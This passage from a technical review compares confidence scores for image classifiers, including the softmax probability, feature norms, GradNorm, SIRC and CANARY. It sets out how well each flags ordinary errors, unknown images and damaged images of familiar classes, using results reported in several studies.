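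The DenseNet's 0.369 is well below chance, so its wrong predictions tended to have larger norms than its correct ones. Reversing the score would give 0.631, which is still far below MSP. Images with strong evidence for two classes could be responsible, since features such as (5, 5) have a large norm but can leave two classes tied. Xia and Bouganis did not investigate the cause. They had expected the norm not to help detect errors, because its formula leaves out the last layer's weights. They tested only p = 1, so another norm order might do better.

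GradNorm multiplies the 1-norm by a measure of how uneven the softmax output is. With 200 classes, this measure is 1.99 when the network is certain of one class and 1.98 when it is evenly split between two, so it does little to offset the norm's weakness among images with only one or two plausible classes. GradNorm ranks predictions for these images almost entirely by the norm.

### The norm on unknown images

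The same 1-norm can detect images that look nothing like the training data very well. On the ResNet-50, it separated correct predictions from random noise with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.893 for MSP. For microscope images of bowel tissue, the figures were 0.973 and 0.949. But on unknown classes that resemble the known ones, the norm's AUROC was only 0.523, compared with 0.856 for MSP.

Even on this task, the norm's performance can vary widely between networks. In *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, Begon and Geurts compared the 2-norm of the features with the angle between the features and the predicted class's weights. They also tested a projection score that combines the two and closely resembles the max logit. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from TinyImageNet images, averaged over three training runs. These figures don't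 directly measure how well the scores flag errors on CIFAR-10 itself.

| Network | MSP | Norm | Angle | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.871 | 0.802 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| WideResNet | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.887 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.855 | 0.468 | 0.897 | 0.836 |

The angle outperformed the norm on all three networks. On the DenseNet, the norm was slightly worse than chance, and adding it to the angle lowered performance by 0.061. This doesn't mean norm scores are generally unsuitable for DenseNets, because when Begon and Geurts trained the same designs on CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's norm did better than the ResNet's, at 0.601 to 0.520.

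The norm's performance can vary even with the random starting weights. For separating CIFAR-10 images from random noise, the ResNet's norm had an average AUROC of 0.54 ± 0.33 over three runs, compared with 0.92 ± 0.03 for the angle. A norm threshold that works on one copy of a network may therefore fail after retraining on the same data with the same design.

### Which scores lead on errors and under shift

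A broader comparison found that probability-based scores are best for ordinary errors, while other scores often do better on unknown images. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested about 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a large pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader groups, and the 200-class TinyImageNet.

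The error test compared correct and wrong predictions on ordinary test images. The unknown-image test compared images from other collections with correct predictions only. This second test left out the network's errors on ordinary images, so how a score ranked those errors did not affect the score's result.

They sorted the other collections into near, middle and far groups by how much their images differed from the training data, as measured with CLIP's features. Within each group they ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC, then used statistical tests to find which ones they could not distinguish from the best. The results show which scores are among the best, but not how far ahead of the rest they are.

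On ordinary errors, the leading group for both network types consisted mainly of scores calculated from the softmax probabilities. MSP was among them, along with generalised entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. Under shift, the two network types favoured different scores:

| Images | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, generalised entropy and similar scores |
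| Near unknown images | Max logit, energy, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Middle and far unknown images | fDBD, CTM, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

Energy is a smoothed version of the max logit. NNGuide scales a logit score by how similar an image's features are to those of training images. CTM compares the direction of the features with the typical direction for each class. The kernel PCA error measures how badly the main patterns in the training features reproduce a new image's features.

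Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. When VGG-13 learned many classes, its features clustered tightly around their class averages, which pointed in nearly the same directions as the class weights. Scores based on directions and boundary distances identify unknown images well in that case. The transformer's classes were less compact and less closely aligned with the weights, which may be why scores that don't depend on class averages did better.

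GradNorm's success on the transformer is only weak evidence for feature norms. The comparison did not include the norm alone, and GradNorm benefited from first projecting the features onto the main directions of the predicted class, which changes their size. Because layer normalisation comes just before the last layer, the 1-norm doesn't mainly measure size. All the shifted images belonged to unknown classes, so the results don't show whether GradNorm can find errors on damaged images of known classes.

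Averaging softmax outputs sometimes helped flag ordinary errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier averaged the outputs from running each image through the network 50 times with different parts randomly switched off. The best AUGRC with averaging was 6% lower than the best without it on TinyImageNet, but 16% higher on CIFAR-10. Some of this difference may come from accuracy, since averaging can change the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the two best results also came from networks trained in different ways.

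### SIRC: using the norm only when it is unusually small

A score that is bad at finding errors can still help MSP with unknown images if it affects only the images with unusual values. This is the idea behind SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), which Xia and Bouganis designed for classifiers that encounter both ordinary errors and unknown classes. With MSP and the 1-norm, its formula is

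score = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + e^(−(norm − a)/s))

Here s is the standard deviation of the norm on familiar images, and a is their mean norm minus 3s. The second factor multiplies the uncertainty left by the MSP. It is close to 1 for a typical norm and grows quickly once the norm falls below a. The table shows its effect on an image with an MSP of 0.95.

| Feature norm | Multiplier | MSP that gives the same score at an average norm |
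|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05 | 0.950 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 1.14 | 0.946 |
| 3 below | 2.00 | 0.905 |
| 5 below | 8.39 | 0.600 |

An unusually large norm makes almost no difference, because the multiplier can't fall below 1. A small norm also has little effect on the score of an extremely confident prediction. For example, an image with an MSP of 0.9999 and a norm 5 standard deviations below average gets the same score as one with an MSP of 0.9992 and an average norm. If the MSP is rounded to exactly 1, the norm has no effect.

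Simpler combinations lack this protection. GradNorm's product lets the norm affect the ranking at every level of confidence, and adding a constant to all the norms would change the ranking. A weighted sum detects errors less well as the weight on the norm rises. SIRC also sets its parameters from the mean and standard deviation, so it needs no tuning on examples of unknown images.

The table shows how SIRC did on the ResNet-50. Each row gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from one type of unknown image.

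| Unknown images | MSP | 1-norm alone | SIRC with MSP and 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes similar to the known ones | 0.856 | 0.523 | 0.856 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.948 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.893 | 0.974 | 0.907 |
| Average over nine collections | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.915 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of unknown images accepted fell modestly, from 43.3% to 40.3%. On ordinary errors, SIRC's AUROC was less than 0.002 below the softmax score's on all three networks, even the DenseNet, where the norm alone ranked errors the wrong way round.

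Using the residual norm as the second score alongside MSP gave larger gains, raising the average AUROC on unknown images to 0.926. The residual norm is the size of what remains of the features after removing the main directions in which the training features vary, and a larger residual means less confidence. Replacing MSP with softmax entropy in this combination raised the average AUROC to 0.934.

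The benefit of using SIRC depends on how often unknown images appear and how heavily accepting one is penalized. Xia and Bouganis varied both and found that MSP was best when ordinary errors accounted for most of the total penalty. SIRC overtook MSP as unknown images became more common or were penalized more heavily. A user can set the penalty for each mistake, but often won't know how many unknown images to expect.

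### SIRC on damaged images of familiar classes

The small drop in performance on ordinary errors did not carry over to all shifted images. Shin and Kim compared their own method, CANARY, with 19 others, including two versions of SIRC. Their 77 test conditions contain only familiar classes, so a prediction on a blurred or unusual image may well be right. The table gives the average AUROC over those conditions for their five main ImageNet networks and for DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabeled images.

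| Network | MSP | SIRC with 1-norm | SIRC with residual norm | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8362 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8378 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8271 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8515 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8285 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 |
| DINOv2 | 0.8519 | 0.8550 | 0.8526 | 0.8538 |

Adding the 1-norm to MSP lowered AUROC on all five main networks, by between 0.001 and 0.018. The raw max logit did even worse, scoring 0.802 on ViT-B/16. On DINOv2, however, SIRC with the 1-norm had the highest average of the 20 methods in the main comparison. It improved on MSP for every type of image damage, with the largest gain on noisy images (0.843 to 0.853). On paintings and other renditions, it raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.844.

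ViT-B/16's AUROC fell most on digital damage such as pixelation and compression, from 0.855 to 0.820, and by only 0.002 on noisy images. SIRC's formula may explain the difference, because it leaves the MSP ranking mostly intact as long as familiar images have ordinary norms. If damage shrinks the features of almost every image, the multiplier is large for all of them, and each further standard deviation drop in norm multiplies the remaining doubt by about 2.7. Differences in norm can then reorder correct and wrong predictions throughout the ranking.

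A network whose norms vary little on clean images would be especially vulnerable, because even a small shrinkage would amount to several standard deviations. Müller and Hein found such small variation in a ViT-B/16 trained with augreg, and Shin and Kim's main ViT-B/16 was also trained with augreg. Shin and Kim don't report how damage changed that model's norms, so this explanation is a guess.

The difficulty arises because a small norm can indicate either an unknown class or a damaged picture of a known class. Lowering the score, as SIRC does, is appropriate for an unknown class because every answer is wrong, but the answer may still be right for a damaged picture.

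### How CANARY adds feature information

CANARY compares an image with training images of its predicted class instead of measuring the size of its features. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance from the image's remaining features to the 100th-nearest training example of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class.

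To combine this distance with MSP, CANARY converts both to percentiles among correctly classified validation images. It then adds their logarithms with a weight w:

score = w × ln(percentile of MSP) + (1 − w) × ln(percentile of typicality)

Shin and Kim chose w using only unshifted labelled images. It was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, 0.80 for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, so MSP always had most of the weight. The stored training examples for ViT-B/16 take up about 0.6 gigabytes.

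CANARY matched or beat MSP's AUROC in 379 of the 385 conditions on the five main networks, and its largest loss was 0.0002. SIRC with the residual norm did so in 215 and lost up to 0.039. But CANARY's average gains were small, from 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 to 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4. It helped most on natural changes, including a gain of 0.028 for EfficientNet-B4 on paintings and other renditions.

### What the features add to MSP

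Shin and Kim argue that features can add information because MSP reduces them to a single number. ViT-B/16 has 768 features. For any given image, MSP changes fastest along one direction in feature space, and tiny changes in the 767 perpendicular directions leave it almost unchanged. The features therefore contain information that MSP lacks, but this doesn't show that the information is related to errors.

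To find out what was useful, they varied how they measured an image's distance from the training data. Comparing the image only with its predicted class, instead of with all classes, raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 0.056 on ViT-B/16, but by only about 0.002 after they combined the distance with MSP. They conclude that MSP already contains most of the features' information about class separation. They believe the remaining useful information is whether an image looks typical of its predicted class in feature directions outside the main ones.

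They see further support for this in the two versions of SIRC, which use the same formula. The residual norm did better than the 1-norm on all five main networks, which suggests that overall size is the wrong thing to add. On DINOv2, however, the 1-norm did better.

Another of Shin and Kim's tests weakens the case for removing the main directions. They varied the share of directions CANARY removed from none to 90%, and its average AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five networks. On Swin-B, removing none instead of 512 changed it by less than 0.001, although CANARY's gain over MSP there was 0.008. They explain that the main directions mostly repeat what MSP contains, so keeping them does no harm. That may be right, but it also means a distance to the predicted class using all the features would have worked almost as well.

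The comparison also leaves open whether a better logit score could have produced the same gains. Shin and Kim used labelled images to tune w, but they did not tune the temperature of MSP, and they tested neither the logit margin nor logit p-normalisation. They found that CANARY helps most where MSP ranks errors badly. For example, of two ViT-B/16 models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, the one with an MSP AUROC of 0.878 on clean images gained 0.0008 under shift, while the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. Cattelan and Silva found that changing how a score uses the logits can bring large gains on networks with weak MSP, including some EfficientNets. Part of CANARY's benefit may therefore come from correcting a poor softmax ranking, which wouldn't require features.

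Combining MSP with features carelessly can make error detection much worse. Shin and Kim tested an existing OOD detection rule that multiplies a logit score by a measure of how well the main patterns in the training features reproduce the image's features. Applying this rule to MSP lowered the average AUROC by 0.056 to 0.106 on four networks. The rule compares an image with all classes together, so it can lower the score of a correct prediction because the image is unusual.

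CANARY also misses errors in which the features are typical of the wrong class. If a damaged picture of a cat produces features typical of a dog, their distance to the dog examples is small, so CANARY does not flag the error. Shin and Kim suggest adding distance to the decision boundary or information from the image itself to catch such errors. They also say they have no mathematical proof of when the combination works, and that the link between weak MSP and larger gains may not hold beyond the networks and shifts they studied.

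### Adding size or dividing it out

SIRC lowers confidence when the features are small, whereas logit p-normalisation removes the size of the logits altogether, yet each has improved on MSP in some tests. In the earlier example, p-normalisation assigns higher confidence to the image with leading centred logits of 10 and 8 than to the one with 20 and 18. A score that increases with size would reverse that ranking.

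MSP already depends partly on size, because lengthening a feature vector without changing its direction usually raises MSP. Adding a norm to MSP gives size more weight, while dividing the logits by their norm removes its effect. Which change helps depends on whether softmax gives size too little or too much weight in a given network.

For errors on familiar classes, the clearest evidence for dividing out the norm comes from networks trained with label smoothing. Xia and colleagues found that, among predictions with the same MSP, a larger top logit indicated error in such a network, but not in one trained without smoothing. On VGG16, the max logit did slightly worse than plain MSP even after normalisation, which is mild evidence against dividing out the norm.

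The very low AUROC of the 1-norm on Xia and Bouganis's DenseNet doesn't show whether adding the norm to MSP would help, because it compares all correct predictions with all wrong ones, not just those with similar MSP. A norm that is useless by itself could still improve MSP by separating correct and wrong predictions that MSP can't, while one that ranks errors fairly well might add nothing if MSP already contains the same information. SIRC tests the combination directly, and its results on the damaged images favour adding the 1-norm only for DINOv2.

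The feature norm can also change without altering any logit gap, so on a single network it might help to divide out the size of the logits and still use a very small feature norm as a warning. Neither Xia and Bouganis nor Shin and Kim tested that combination.

The evidence for using size is stronger for unknown images, but mainly for those very unlike the training data, such as noise and bowel tissue. Removing size from the max logit can still help with unknown images, as it did in Zhang and Xiang's cosine test and on Begon and Geurts's DenseNet.

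A small norm is also safer to interpret than a large one, because it limits the margin, while a large norm doesn't guarantee a large margin. SIRC therefore lowers scores for small norms but raises them only a little for large ones. The losses on ViT-B/16 show that this isn't enough when damage shifts the norms of images that the network still classifies correctly.

Someone with labelled examples can check which method suits a network by grouping predictions with similar MSP and comparing the correct and wrong ones in each group. If the wrong predictions have larger logits, p-normalisation is worth trying. If they have smaller feature norms, SIRC may help. The check should include damaged images if the classifier will encounter them. Unknown images need a separate comparison, because a norm that detects them well may not help detect errors on familiar classes.
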